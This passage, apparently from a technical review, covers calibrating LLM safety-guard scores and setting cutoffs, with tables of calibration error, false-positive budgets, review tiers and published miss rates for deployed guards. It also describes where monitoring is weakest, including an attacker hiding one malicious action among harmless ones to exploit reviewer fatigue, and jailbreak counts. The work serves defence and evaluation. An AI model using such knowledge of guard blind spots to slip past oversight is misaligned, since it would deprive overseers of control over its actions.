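| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.927 | 0.849 | 8.8% | 0.085 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.873 | 0.781 | 9.5% | 0.098 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.927 | 0.848 | 10.9% | 0.104 |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 0.906 | 0.823 | 11.8% | 0.108 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.877 | 0.746 | 11.9% | 0.119 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.841 | 0.758 | 12.7% | 0.127 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.941 | 0.828 | 13.8% | 0.113 |
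| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.773 | 0.353 | 19.8% | 0.183 |

Qwen3Guard 8B has the best AUPRC of all 13 guards but a higher ECE than Llama Guard 3, which ranks inputs much less well. Newer guards are not clearly better calibrated than older ones, since Llama Guard 4 has a higher ECE than Llama Guard 3. These ECEs are averages, and a guard's ECE can vary widely between datasets. Qwen3Guard 8B's ECE was 27% on OpenAI's moderation dataset and 3% on a set of responses to XSTest prompts.

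Two of these guards also appear in the older audit, with different results. On ToxicChat, Liu and colleagues measured an ECE of 14.5% for Llama Guard 3 and 19.8% for WildGuard, while Lek and colleagues measured 7.7% and 8.0%. Differences in prompt templates, bins or the definition of ECE might explain the gap. Whatever the cause, ECE values from different papers shouldn't be put in one table.

Guards seem to be better calibrated than general-purpose models doing the same job. On benchmarks that did not overlap with the guards' known training data, the four guards in Hu's study had an average ECE of 13%, against 20.5% for the six general models. Asking the general models to state a confidence from 1 to 10 gave a lower ECE than their token probabilities in every case. For Llama-3.1-8B, the ECE was 19% instead of 37%. Stated confidence still has the drawback of producing many tied scores.

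### Temperature scaling

Retraining a guard to fix its probabilities is expensive, so most corrections adjust the scores afterwards. The simplest is temperature scaling. If z is the "unsafe" logit minus the "safe" logit, then

new score = 1 / (1 + exp(−z / T))

Guo and colleagues choose T by minimising the negative log-likelihood on held-out labelled data, a loss that penalises confident errors heavily.

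As with ShieldGemma's temperature setting, a T above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5, which can change decisions at any cutoff except 0.5. With T = 2, a raw score of 0.95 becomes 0.81, and a cutoff of 0.9 no longer flags that input. A cutoff of 0.9 on the new scores is equivalent to 0.988 on the raw ones, or to 0.997 with T = 2.7, the smallest temperature that Hu fitted. Cutoffs below 0.5 flag more inputs instead. A raw score of 0.05 becomes 0.19, so a cutoff of 0.1 now flags an input that it used to pass. A team that adds a temperature to a guard in use therefore has to convert its cutoff at the same time.

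The method works well when the labelled data resemble the inputs the guard will see. Guo and colleagues reduced ECE from as much as 16.5% to below 2.5% on every image dataset they tried. Na reduced the ECE of a guard called ResponseGuard from 4.3% to 1.5%. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that temperature scaling lowered the ECE of overconfident guards, including Llama Guard and ShieldGemma.

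Liu and colleagues had less success, probably because they fitted each temperature on XSTest and then used it on all the other datasets. For responses, average ECE fell for eight of the nine guards, mostly by one to three points, but rose from 11.4% to 14.5% for MD-Judge, which had been the best calibrated. They then refitted the temperatures for the three Llama Guards on 100 WildGuardMix training examples and tested them on its test set.

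| Guard and task | No correction | Temperature from XSTest | Temperature from WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, prompts | 28.6% | 26.0% | 19.9% |
| Llama Guard 2, prompts | 26.8% | 26.0% | 19.9% |
| Llama Guard 3, prompts | 20.5% | 20.4% | 16.4% |
| Llama Guard, responses | 14.2% | 14.0% | 11.6% |
| Llama Guard 2, responses | 12.8% | 13.6% | 9.8% |
| Llama Guard 3, responses | 11.1% | 13.0% | 8.6% |

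A hundred relevant examples did more good than 450 less relevant ones, but the ECE on prompts was still high. One likely reason is that these guards' errors were one-sided. The original Llama Guard missed 61% of the harmful prompts in WildGuardMix and flagged only 2% of the benign ones, and a temperature can't move scores towards "unsafe" across the board. Platt scaling, an older method, can do so because it adds a constant:

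new score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × z + b)))

Temperature scaling is the case where b is zero and a is 1/T. With any other b, Platt scaling also changes decisions at 0.5.

A low ECE after temperature scaling may just mean that a poor guard's confidence is now low enough to match its accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B was right on 54% of Hu's items, so its average confidence must fall to about 54% for its ECE to be near zero. Temperature scaling also can't restore information that the scores have lost. Na found that 99.8% of a reasoning guard's scores were at zero or one, and inputs tied at those values stay tied at any temperature.

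### Contextual calibration

The next method, contextual calibration, needs no labelled data, but despite its name it was not designed to make probabilities accurate. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found that GPT-3 favoured some answers regardless of the input. When they asked it whether a review was positive but replaced the review with "N/A", it gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%. They reasoned that this should be 50% for an input without content, so they divided each answer's probability by the probability the same answer got for that input.

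For a guard, let p be the score of an input and e the score of an empty input. After rescaling so that the two labels add up to 1,

new score = (p / e) / (p / e + (1 − p) / (1 − e))

The new score is 0.5 exactly when p equals e, so contextual calibration at a cutoff of 0.5 makes the same decisions as the raw scores with a cutoff of e. Zhao and colleagues say in a footnote that their aim is distinct from statistical calibration. One of their examples shows that the method is meant to correct a poorly placed cutoff. GPT-3 called too many film reviews positive at a cutoff of 0.5, but it would have been 94% accurate at a cutoff of 0.68.

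Liu and colleagues applied the method to guards, using a single space as the empty input. They concluded that it was the most effective of the three corrections for prompts, except with WildGuard. However, two of their seven prompt datasets contain only harmful prompts, so raising every score tends to lower the ECE on them automatically. The last two columns of this table exclude those two datasets.

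| Guard | Score for a space | ECE, all 7 datasets | After correction | ECE, 5 mixed datasets | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.245 | 28.5% | 25.8% | 19.7% | 17.8% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.011 | 22.9% | 20.0% | 20.7% | 22.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.095 | 16.1% | 15.4% | 19.2% | 19.9% |
| Aegis Defensive | 0.706 | 22.7% | 21.7% | 19.7% | 15.2% |
| Aegis Permissive | 0.469 | 22.0% | 21.8% | 15.5% | 15.7% |
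| WildGuard | 0.005 | 14.4% | 24.1% | 18.1% | 33.7% |

Over all seven datasets, the correction helped five of the six guards, but on the five datasets with both safe and harmful prompts, it helped only two. WildGuard's results show why. It gives a blank prompt (a single space) a score of 0.005, so after the correction it flags any prompt with a raw score above 0.005. Its ECE fell from 6.3% to 0.1% on the all-harmful HarmBench prompts, but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation dataset, where about 69% of prompts are safe.

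Liu and colleagues describe the guards' confident "safe" verdicts on a prompt containing only a space as a sign of bias. This seems wrong for a safety classifier. Although "N/A" is neither a positive nor a negative review, a blank prompt is harmless, so a good guard should give it a score near zero. The correction does the most damage to the guards that do so.

It can still produce a useful cutoff. Tasawong and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3's F1 on their Southeast Asian benchmark peaked at a cutoff of 0.1. For the same guard it gives 0.095, though the closeness may well be a coincidence.

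When the guards classified responses, contextual calibration helped only two of the nine, and MD-Judge's average ECE rose from 11.4% to 33.3%. Liu and colleagues suggest that an empty input is a poor substitute when the guard reads a prompt and a response together. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar failure on the task of judging whether a sentence answers a question. When both the question and the sentence were replaced with "N/A", the model favoured "yes", perhaps because the two texts matched.

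### Batch calibration

Zhou and colleagues therefore replace the empty input with a batch of real, unlabelled inputs. They divide the model's probabilities by their average over the batch. For a guard, the formula is the same as for contextual calibration, with e replaced by m, the average score in the batch. A cutoff of 0.5 on the new scores is equivalent to a cutoff of m on the old ones.

This makes sense if about half of the batch is harmful. The ten prompts from the earlier example have an average score of 0.48, so the decisions are the same as with a cutoff of 0.5. But if the batch held only the five harmful prompts, the average would be 0.70 and the guard would miss two of them instead of one. With only the five benign prompts, the average would be 0.27 and the guard would flag two instead of one.

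Liu and colleagues used each whole test set as a batch and saw this problem on the all-harmful datasets. WildGuard's ECE rose from 4.4% to 25.2% on SimpleSafetyTests and from 6.3% to 30.6% on the HarmBench prompts. They attribute the method's weak results to such differences in class mix. Across the seven prompt datasets, the method raised the average ECE of all six guards. On responses, it lowered the average ECE of five of the nine guards, but by no more than about three percentage points.

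Batch calibration would work less well on real traffic. If 1% of inputs are harmful and the average score is 0.02, it would flag everything above 0.02. It would therefore be a poor choice for a deployed guard unless someone also moved the cutoff, and then the correction would have achieved little.

These methods are still often used for comparison. *UniGuard* (2026), for example, tests its own calibration method against temperature scaling and contextual calibration. If T, e or m is the same for every input, all three corrections keep the inputs in the same order and so leave the ROC curve unchanged. But if a guard recalculates m for each batch, the same prompt can get different scores depending on the other prompts in its batch, and the order can change.

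### Correcting for prevalence

A guard's scores are calibrated only for a particular mix of harmful and benign prompts. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 of each, and 180 of the harmful prompts and 20 of the benign ones score about 0.9. The score is calibrated on the benchmark, since 90% of those 200 prompts are harmful. Among 10,000 real prompts, though, perhaps only 100 are harmful. If the guard gives each kind of prompt that score at the same rate as before, 18 harmful prompts and 198 benign ones will score about 0.9, so only 8.3% of the prompts with that score will be harmful.

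The general correction follows from Bayes' theorem, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives a version for any number of classes. With two classes it is easiest to write in odds, where the odds of a probability p are p / (1 − p):

new odds = old odds × (odds of harm in traffic) / (odds of harm in the benchmark)

A score of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9. The odds of harm are 1 in the balanced benchmark and 1/99 in the traffic, so the corrected odds are 9/99, a probability of 8.3%. The correction subtracts 4.6 from every input's logit gap. In this traffic, a prompt needs a benchmark score of 0.99 for a 50% chance of harm and 0.9989 for a 90% chance.

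| Score calibrated on a half-harmful benchmark | Chance of harm at 10% prevalence | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 91% | 50% |

Hu writes that a deployment can get calibrated cutoffs by fitting one temperature on held-out data. This works only if the held-out data have the same share of harmful inputs as the deployment. Half the items in Safety-Flag are harmful, so a temperature fitted on them would not give calibrated cutoffs for a deployment with a different share.

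The correction assumes that only prevalence has changed, which statisticians call label shift. Harmful inputs must have the same distribution of scores in the traffic as in the benchmark, and so must benign inputs. This assumption often fails for guards, because real users write differently from the people who build benchmarks, and attackers change their methods. If benign prompts scored near 0.9 twice as often in the traffic as in the benchmark, the true chance of harm at that score would be 4.3%, not 8.3%.

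Other assumptions lead to different probabilities. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) calculates eight sets of corrected probabilities for an example in which prevalence rises from 1% to 5%, and only one of them comes from assuming label shift. A small labelled sample of real traffic is the best check on any of these corrections, though at 1% prevalence even 1,000 prompts would contain only about ten harmful ones.

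A deployer who sets the cutoff to meet a limit on the false-positive rate can skip this correction. The false-positive rate depends only on benign inputs, so under label shift it is the same at any prevalence. The correction also multiplies the odds of every score by the same number, which doesn't change their order.

### What calibration adds to a comparison

Suppose half the inputs in a test are harmful. One guard scores every input either 0.9 or 0.1, and another scores every input either 0.6 or 0.4. Each guard uses its two scores equally often and is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. At a cutoff of 0.5, the first detects 90% of harmful inputs with a 10% false-positive rate, while the second detects 60% with a 40% false-positive rate.

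ECE doesn't distinguish these guards. For this reason, Ferrer (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, argues that calibration metrics should play no role in judging how good a classifier's probabilities are, and recommends proper scoring rules, which reward both calibration and the ability to separate the classes. The Brier score, one such rule, is 0.09 for the first guard and 0.24 for the second. In Lek and colleagues' results, Qwen3Guard 8B has a higher ECE than ShieldGemma 9B but a lower Brier score, because its better ranking outweighs its worse calibration.

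*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) recommends splitting such a score into a calibration part and a ranking part, so that readers can see which one causes a difference. The split helps in choosing a guard, because a deployer with labelled data can often fix poor calibration easily by rescaling the scores, but rescaling can't fix poor ranking. Qwen3Guard's high ECE is therefore a weaker reason to reject it than a low detection rate at the highest false-positive rate the deployer will accept would be.

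Calibration gives a cutoff a meaning. If two guards' scores are calibrated on the traffic they both see, at least 70% of the inputs each guard flags at a cutoff of 0.7 are harmful, though their detection rates and false-positive rates at that cutoff may still be very different. A team that thinks in terms of false alarms may find it more useful to convert each score to the false-positive rate that results from using it as the cutoff, which requires only benign inputs.

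## Choosing a cutoff for a deployment

A deployer who trusts a guard's scores as probabilities, and can say how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, can calculate the cutoff directly. Many deployers can't do both, but they can decide what share of benign inputs they are willing to flag and set the cutoff to match, which requires only a sample of benign inputs.

### Setting the cutoff from costs

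Suppose an input has probability p of being harmful, a false alarm costs C_FP and a miss costs C_FN. Flagging the input costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average, and letting it through costs p × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when the second cost is larger, which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the cutoff is 0.5. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff is 1/21, or about 0.048. About 20 in 21 inputs with a score of 0.048 are benign, so by flagging them the deployer accepts about 20 false alarms for each additional harmful input caught.

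The probabilities have to be right for the deployment's own traffic. If the scores are calibrated on a benchmark where half the examples are harmful, but only 0.1% of traffic is harmful, correcting for prevalence puts this cutoff at 0.98 on the benchmark's scale. Small errors in the score matter a lot near that cutoff, since benchmark scores of 0.95 and 0.99 correspond to a 1.9% and a 9% chance of harm.

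A team with labelled data can choose a cutoff without relying on probabilities, by trying many cutoffs and keeping the one with the lowest weighted sum of error rates. Kramár and colleagues did this on validation data for their Gemini probes, which detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They gave false alarms in ordinary traffic a weight of 50 and missed attacks a weight of 5. They also gave false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions a weight of 2, but their validation data contain no such questions, so that weight affected only the test results.

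With those weights, the false alarm rate counts ten times as much as the miss rate. But because benign inputs are far more common than attacks, a single miss can still count more than a single false alarm. It counts about 100 times as much if 0.1% of traffic is harmful, and about 10 times as much if 1% is. A team that copies such weights should work out what they imply for its own traffic.

### Turning a false-positive budget into daily volumes

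When the probabilities are doubtful or people can't agree on how to weigh false positives against false negatives, it is simpler to choose a false-positive rate and set the cutoff at the matching quantile of benign scores. This is the same method used to compare guards at equal false-positive rates.

A limit on FPR is easier to judge as a daily count of false flags. Suppose a service receives one million requests a day and 0.1% are harmful, which is 1,000 harmful requests and 999,000 benign ones. A guard with 90% detection and a 1% FPR produces 900 correct flags and 9,990 false ones, so its precision is about 8%.

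| FPR | False flags a day | Precision, if detection stays at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 47% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 64% |

Detection would fall as the cutoff rose, so the last two precisions are optimistic.

A deployer can also use these counts to check the budget. At a 1% FPR, the guard raises 11.1 false alarms for each harmful request it catches. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the guard is worth running, because it reduces the daily harm from errors from the equivalent of 20,000 false alarms to 11,990. If a miss is only five times as bad, running the guard at this cutoff does more harm than having no guard.

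Staffing can also set the budget. If reviewers can read 2,000 flags a day and about 900 of those will be correct, only 1,100 can be false, which allows an FPR of about 0.11%.

### How many benign inputs a budget needs

If a guard's true FPR is p, it will flag about n × p of n benign inputs, with a standard deviation of roughly √(n × p) when p is small. A 95% range is about two standard deviations either way, so the relative error is 2 / √(n × p). Setting this to 50% gives n × p = 16, or

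n = 16 / p

Estimating a 1% FPR to within 50% of its true value takes about 1,600 benign inputs, and a 0.1% FPR takes about 16,000. Getting within 20% requires about 100 false alarms, which means 10,000 inputs at a 1% FPR. These figures assume independent inputs, and ten messages from one conversation contain less information than ten from separate users.

### Staying under the budget with stated confidence

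The plain quantile sets the cutoff to match the budget with no margin, so the true FPR exceeds the budget about half the time. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) demonstrated this in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, using 1,000 simulated datasets and a 5% budget. Only about half of the resulting cutoffs had a true FPR below 5%, and cross-validation did no better.

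Their remedy is to flag fewer of the benign sample than the budget allows. Let b be the budget, n the number of benign inputs in the sample, and m the number of them that the cutoff will flag. Now consider the ideal cutoff, which exactly a share b of all benign inputs would exceed. The chosen cutoff is too low only if m or fewer of the sample's scores lie above the ideal one. The number that do so follows a binomial distribution, so the rule is to take the largest m for which

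P(Binomial(n, b) ≤ m) ≤ δ

where δ is the accepted chance of going over budget. With 1,600 benign inputs, a 1% budget and δ = 5%, m is 9. The cutoff goes just above the tenth-highest benign score. The smallest sample that works at all is log δ / log(1 − b), which is 299 inputs for a 1% budget and 2,995 for 0.1%.

Conformal prediction, a related method, gives a weaker guarantee for less data. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, apply it to language models that screen email for phishing and spam. For each new email they calculate

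p-value = (1 + number of benign scores at or above the new one) / (n + 1)

and flag the email if this is at most the budget. The p-value is not a probability of harm. It ranks the email against known benign ones. The resulting FPR stays within budget on average over possible benign samples, but any single sample can give a cutoff that exceeds it. With 1,600 inputs and a 1% budget, that happens about 47% of the time.

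| Benign sample | Flagged by plain quantile, 1% budget | Flagged by conformal rule | Flagged for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| 1,600 | 16 | 15 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 99 | 83 |

A stricter cutoff gives more confidence that the true FPR is within the limit, but it detects fewer harmful inputs. A larger benign sample allows a less strict cutoff at the same confidence. For example, the earlier guard with normally distributed scores and an AUROC of 0.942 detects about 46% of harmful inputs at a 1% FPR. A cutoff that flags 4 inputs in a benign sample of 1,000 detects about 33%, and one that flags 83 in a sample of 10,000 detects about 43%.

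Bista and colleagues report a much bigger difference between the conformal rule and an ordinary cutoff than this table suggests. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the classifier and a 1% budget, the ordinary cutoff, set on validation data, gave an FPR of 4.0% on test emails. The conformal cutoff gave 0.8%, but detection fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the ordinary cutoff's higher FPR on test emails, because a cutoff with a 4% FPR should have flagged about 68 of the 1,705 benign validation emails, and this one flagged 17.

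Tied scores are the more likely cause. Claude returned only 11 distinct values, so many benign emails can share the score at the quantile. The conformal formula counts ties against the new email, which moves the cutoff up to the next value. Counting the flags at the actual cutoff would give about the same protection.

Ties also made GPT-4o's conformal cutoff very strict, with an FPR of 0.1% and detection of 56%. When Bista and colleagues averaged its scores over three runs with random sampling, the number of distinct values rose to 105, and detection reached 73% at an FPR of 0.5%.

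Both guarantees assume that the benign sample and future benign inputs come from the same source, that nobody adjusts the guard after seeing the sample, and that every input in the sample is in fact benign. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) shows that mislabelled items make the cutoff too conservative, and corrects for this with a lower one.

Mislabelling matters most for small budgets. A team might treat unlabelled traffic as benign because only 0.1% of it is harmful. A sample of 1,600 requests would then include one or two harmful ones, which would barely affect the cutoff for a 1% budget. A 0.1% budget needs 16,000 requests, and about 16 of those would be harmful. The confidence rule lets the cutoff flag only nine of the 16,000, so if the harmful requests score highest, the cutoff ends up above several of them.

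The same mathematics can limit missed harm. *CORA* (2026), which describes a safeguard for agents that operate phones, finds the most permissive cutoff for which

(harmful actions passed in the sample + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ budget

The budget for missed harmful actions is a percentage of all actions, not just harmful ones. If 0.1% of actions are harmful, a guard that passes everything meets a 1% budget, so a useful budget has to be well below the share of actions that are harmful. A limit on misses also depends on future attacks resembling those in the sample. That assumption is harder to defend than the same assumption about benign users, because attackers adapt.

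### Best F1, Youden's index and the lowest harmful score

Researchers often choose a cutoff by maximising a summary measure, and each measure implies how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. For F1, this ratio depends on the guard. Flagging one more input raises F1 only if the probability that the input is harmful is more than half the current F1, so with calibrated scores the best cutoff is half the best F1. A guard with a best F1 of 0.8 gets a cutoff of 0.4, which treats a miss as 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. If harmful inputs become rarer and the best F1 falls to 0.2, the cutoff falls to 0.1, which treats a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm, even though each miss does the same harm as before.

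Youden's index is the detection rate minus the FPR. Maximising it gives the two error rates equal weight, and with calibrated scores the best cutoff equals the prevalence of harmful inputs. That cutoff is 0.5 on a test set where half the inputs are harmful. In traffic where 0.1% are harmful, the cutoff is 0.001, which flags every input with an above-average chance of harm and amounts to counting a miss as 999 times as bad as a false alarm.

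A third rule sets the cutoff at the lowest score among the known harmful items, so the guard misses none of them. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, applied this rule and Youden's index to three guards they had trained, using 100 harmful and 100 benign items. The FPRs below follow from their precision figures.

| Guard | Rule | Cutoff | Detection | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
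| BERT | Youden's index | 0.48 | 86% | 6% |
| BERT | Lowest harmful score | 0.13 | 100% | 59% |
| GPT-2 | Youden's index | 0.37 | 85% | 25% |
| GPT-2 | Lowest harmful score | 0.15 | 100% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Both | 0.80 | 100% | 3% |

Lowering BERT's cutoff from 0.48 to 0.13 catches the last 14 harmful items but also flags 53 more benign ones. When a cutoff must catch every harmful item, the lowest-scoring one determines it. In the earlier ten-prompt example, that score is 0.34, which gives an FPR of 40%. Without that prompt, the cutoff would be 0.55 and the FPR 20%.

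Llama's apparently excellent result depends on which 100 harmful items were in the test. Elsewhere in their data, Kezins and colleagues found known harmful prompts that scored between 0.002 and 0.070 on the three guards. Including any one of these in the test set would have lowered Llama's cutoff from 0.80 to at most 0.07. Collecting more harmful examples can only lower the cutoff further, so the rule becomes less usable as the data improve.

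A low quantile of the harmful scores, such as the 5th percentile, is much steadier. Cunningham and colleagues similarly set the cutoff for the first guard in their two-stage system so that it flagged the vast majority of their stored attacks.

### Separate cutoffs for blocking, review and logging

A deployment can respond to a score in more ways than blocking or allowing. Suppose a human review costs r and always gives the right answer. Reviewing is cheaper than letting the input through if r is less than p × C_FN, and cheaper than blocking if r is less than (1 − p) × C_FP. The best policy is therefore to review when

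r / C_FN < p < 1 − r / C_FP

If the loss is 1 for a wrongly blocked request, 20 for a missed harmful one and 0.1 for a review, reviewers should see every request whose probability of being harmful is between 0.005 and 0.9. The guard blocks requests above that range and allows those below it. *The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled* (Baharav, Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2025) proves a similar result for medical testing, that testing only people whose scores fall in a middle band requires the fewest tests for a given average error rate.

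Logging can have the lowest cutoff of all, because it interrupts nobody. Its costs are storage and user privacy.

Teams without calibrated scores can give each action its own false-positive budget. Bista and colleagues send an email to an analyst if its p-value is at most 10%, send it to a specialist at 1%, and block it automatically but reversibly at 0.5%. The loosest tier determines the workload. At the million requests a day, a 10% budget would allow almost 100,000 benign requests to reach human reviewers.

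For software agents, the middle response is often to ask the user. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, trained a guard that chooses between executing an action, asking the user and refusing. The guard refuses whenever refusal is the most likely answer. Otherwise it chooses between the other two by comparing their probabilities, using an adjustable cutoff. A deployer can therefore interrupt users less often without letting through actions that the guard would refuse.

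Chen and colleagues suggest three settings. One limits unnecessary questions to 5% of the actions that should run without a question, another limits missed questions to 5% of the actions that needed one, and the third minimises the sum of the two rates. The refusal boundary is fixed, so a deployer who finds it too strict can't loosen it by choosing a different setting.

### How much to escalate to a person

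The review band above is wide because it assumes a perfect reviewer. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who tires, using 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, 83 of them labelled dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. The reviewer caught every dangerous action until reaching a set capacity. After that, reliability fell by two percentage points with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%.

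| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through | If the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When fatigue is taken into account, escalating everything lets more danger through than escalating about two-thirds of cases. The study treats the worst misses as 50 times as bad as a false alarm, and this weighting would favour escalating almost everything if fatigue were ignored.

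The simulation also shows how an attacker could exploit fatigue by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. When the guard escalated 88% of routine actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time with 50 harmless actions. When it escalated 26%, the attack did not succeed until there were about 100 harmless actions.

Turan states that these results follow from the assumed fatigue curve and don't measure real people. The best escalation rates are also unlikely to transfer, since two-thirds of the actions in the data are dangerous. In traffic where 0.1% of inputs are harmful, escalating 64% would exhaust any review team. The more useful idea is to find out how many items a reviewer can read carefully and set the review cutoff to send about that many.

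Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers of its coding agent, which normally asks users to approve commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers caught 13.6% of these commands. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

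The decline fits Turan's assumption, but the starting level doesn't. The simulated reviewer begins by catching everything, while real testers caught only 17% even when fresh. The testers weren't trained reviewers, and they were working in a test environment with nothing at stake, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic was also making the case for a product that replaces manual approval. Even with these caveats, the gap is too large to ignore.

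A low reviewer catch rate can nearly eliminate the review band. If reviewers catch only 13.6% of harmful inputs and the other costs stay the same, reviewing is the best choice only for probabilities between about 0.037 and 0.049, and blocking is better above that range. A team should therefore measure its reviewers' catch rate before relying on a review tier, for instance by adding known harmful items to the queue.

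People may do better with fewer, larger decisions. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may need changes more often, which could explain some of the difference, but the higher rejection rate suggests that users do read them.

### Cutoffs for each kind of harm

Missing content that helps someone build a weapon is worse than missing an insult, so a single cutoff for all harms is hard to justify. Wang and Li let each request specify which categories to check and how sensitive the guard should be. They write that high sensitivity acts on weaker signals, but their formula labels 0.7, the strictest requirement for a flag, as "high", so anyone using their presets should check which setting is stricter.

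When each category has its own cutoff, the false positives from all of them count toward one total. If 14 categories each flag 1% of benign inputs, together they could flag up to 14%. To keep the total to 1%, each category could be limited to about 0.07%. Measuring a rate that low to within 50% of its value takes roughly 22,000 benign inputs. The same benign sample can be used for every category, since a harmless prompt is harmless under all of them.

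Harmful examples are scarcer, because each category needs its own. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), which sets separate cutoffs for different parts of an agent's tool calls, notes that five examples can't support a budget below 16.7%. With n examples, the smallest budget the conformal formula allows is 1 / (n + 1). The paper therefore pools rare types, such as credentials, with other high-risk ones.

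False alarms can also concentrate on one group of users, so a chemist can be refused regularly even when the average FPR is low. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) found that Anthropic's guard against weapons-related requests flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a general exam benchmark, but 26% of those from GPQA, a much harder one.

### Guards in series

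When several guards check the same input, the combined error rates depend on what counts as a flag. Suppose two guards each have a 1% FPR and 90% detection. If either can block, the combined FPR can be as high as 2%. If both must agree, it is at most 1%. If their errors were independent, requiring agreement would lower the FPR to 0.01% but also lower detection to 81%. Guards often make the same mistakes, so real systems fall between the case where errors are independent and the case where they are identical.

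Claude Code's permission guard blocks an action only if two stages agree. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a fast first stage answers yes or no, and a second stage reasons about whatever the first one flags. Both use the same model and nearly the same prompt, but the first has an instruction to err on the side of blocking, which works like a low cutoff.

The first stage alone had an 8.5% FPR and missed 6.6% of dangerous actions. Adding the second stage cut the FPR to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. The second stage thus removed about 95% of the false alarms and about 11% of the correct flags.

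For guards that return only a label, each prompt wording works like a possible cutoff, and there is a more rigorous way to choose between them. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) searches for the prompt that passes the most benign queries while keeping the missed-attack rate below a limit at a stated confidence level.

When two guards run in series and both must agree to flag an input, setting the last guard's cutoff on its own gives a safe upper limit on the flag rate of the whole series. Cunningham and colleagues applied their 0.1% limit on WildChat this way. Their later system averages the logits of a probe and a separate classifier, with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. The cutoff for such a system has to be set using the combined scores of benign inputs, because neither guard's own cutoff applies to the average.

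### Published operating points

Few companies publish the error rates of guards they actually run. The table gives figures from Anthropic and Google that are close to deployment.

| System | Benign data or traffic | Flagged | Harmful data | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 | Production traffic | 0.38% | | |
| Constitutional Classifiers, 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic | 0.05% | | |
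| Claude Code auto mode | 10,000 employee tool calls | 0.4% | 52 real dangerous actions | 17% |
| Gemini cyberattack probe | Short ordinary prompts | 0.7% | Short attack prompts | 8.6% |

The rows can't be used to rank the systems, because they cover different harms and traffic. The first two rows include correct refusals as well as mistaken ones, so the FPR should be no higher than the figure given. At 0.05%, a service with a million requests a day would refuse about 500 of them.

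The 2026 figure comes from a month in which the guard scored real traffic without acting on it. In their own comparison, Cunningham and colleagues report 0.073% for the previous generation and 0.036% for an intermediate two-stage system, although they present the 2026 figure as a large improvement on 0.38%. The final system refuses slightly more than the two-stage system, but it uses about an eighth as much compute, and testers found fewer serious jailbreaks per attempt.

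That last difference is weak evidence because it compares one serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts with five in 569,000 for the earlier system. At the earlier system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 1.7 serious jailbreaks.

The previous generation and a single-guard successor both had cutoffs that flagged 0.1% of WildChat, yet they refused only 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic. A cutoff set on a public benign set can therefore flag less than intended, as it did here, or more, as with the Dolly prompts discussed earlier.

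For auto mode, the FPR is reasonably well measured, at 40 false alarms in 10,000 calls. The miss rate is much less certain because it was measured on only 52 actions, and it could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic can tolerate the false alarms because, when an action is blocked, Claude usually just has to look for a safer way to do the task. The system stops to ask a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

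The Gemini probe's error rates vary widely around their averages, depending on the type of input. At the same cutoff, it flagged 6.7% of short, harmless cybersecurity questions and missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. It does best at avoiding false alarms on ordinary traffic, the error that Kramár and colleagues weighted most heavily.

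## Testing whether the cutoff holds on new inputs

A guard's error rates can change on new inputs for three reasons. Its scores may no longer rank harmful inputs above benign ones, they may no longer be accurate as probabilities, or the cutoff may be in the wrong place. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single result at a fixed cutoff can't show which of these happened. Knowing the cause matters because each problem has a different remedy.

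| Problem | Measurement on labelled new inputs | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
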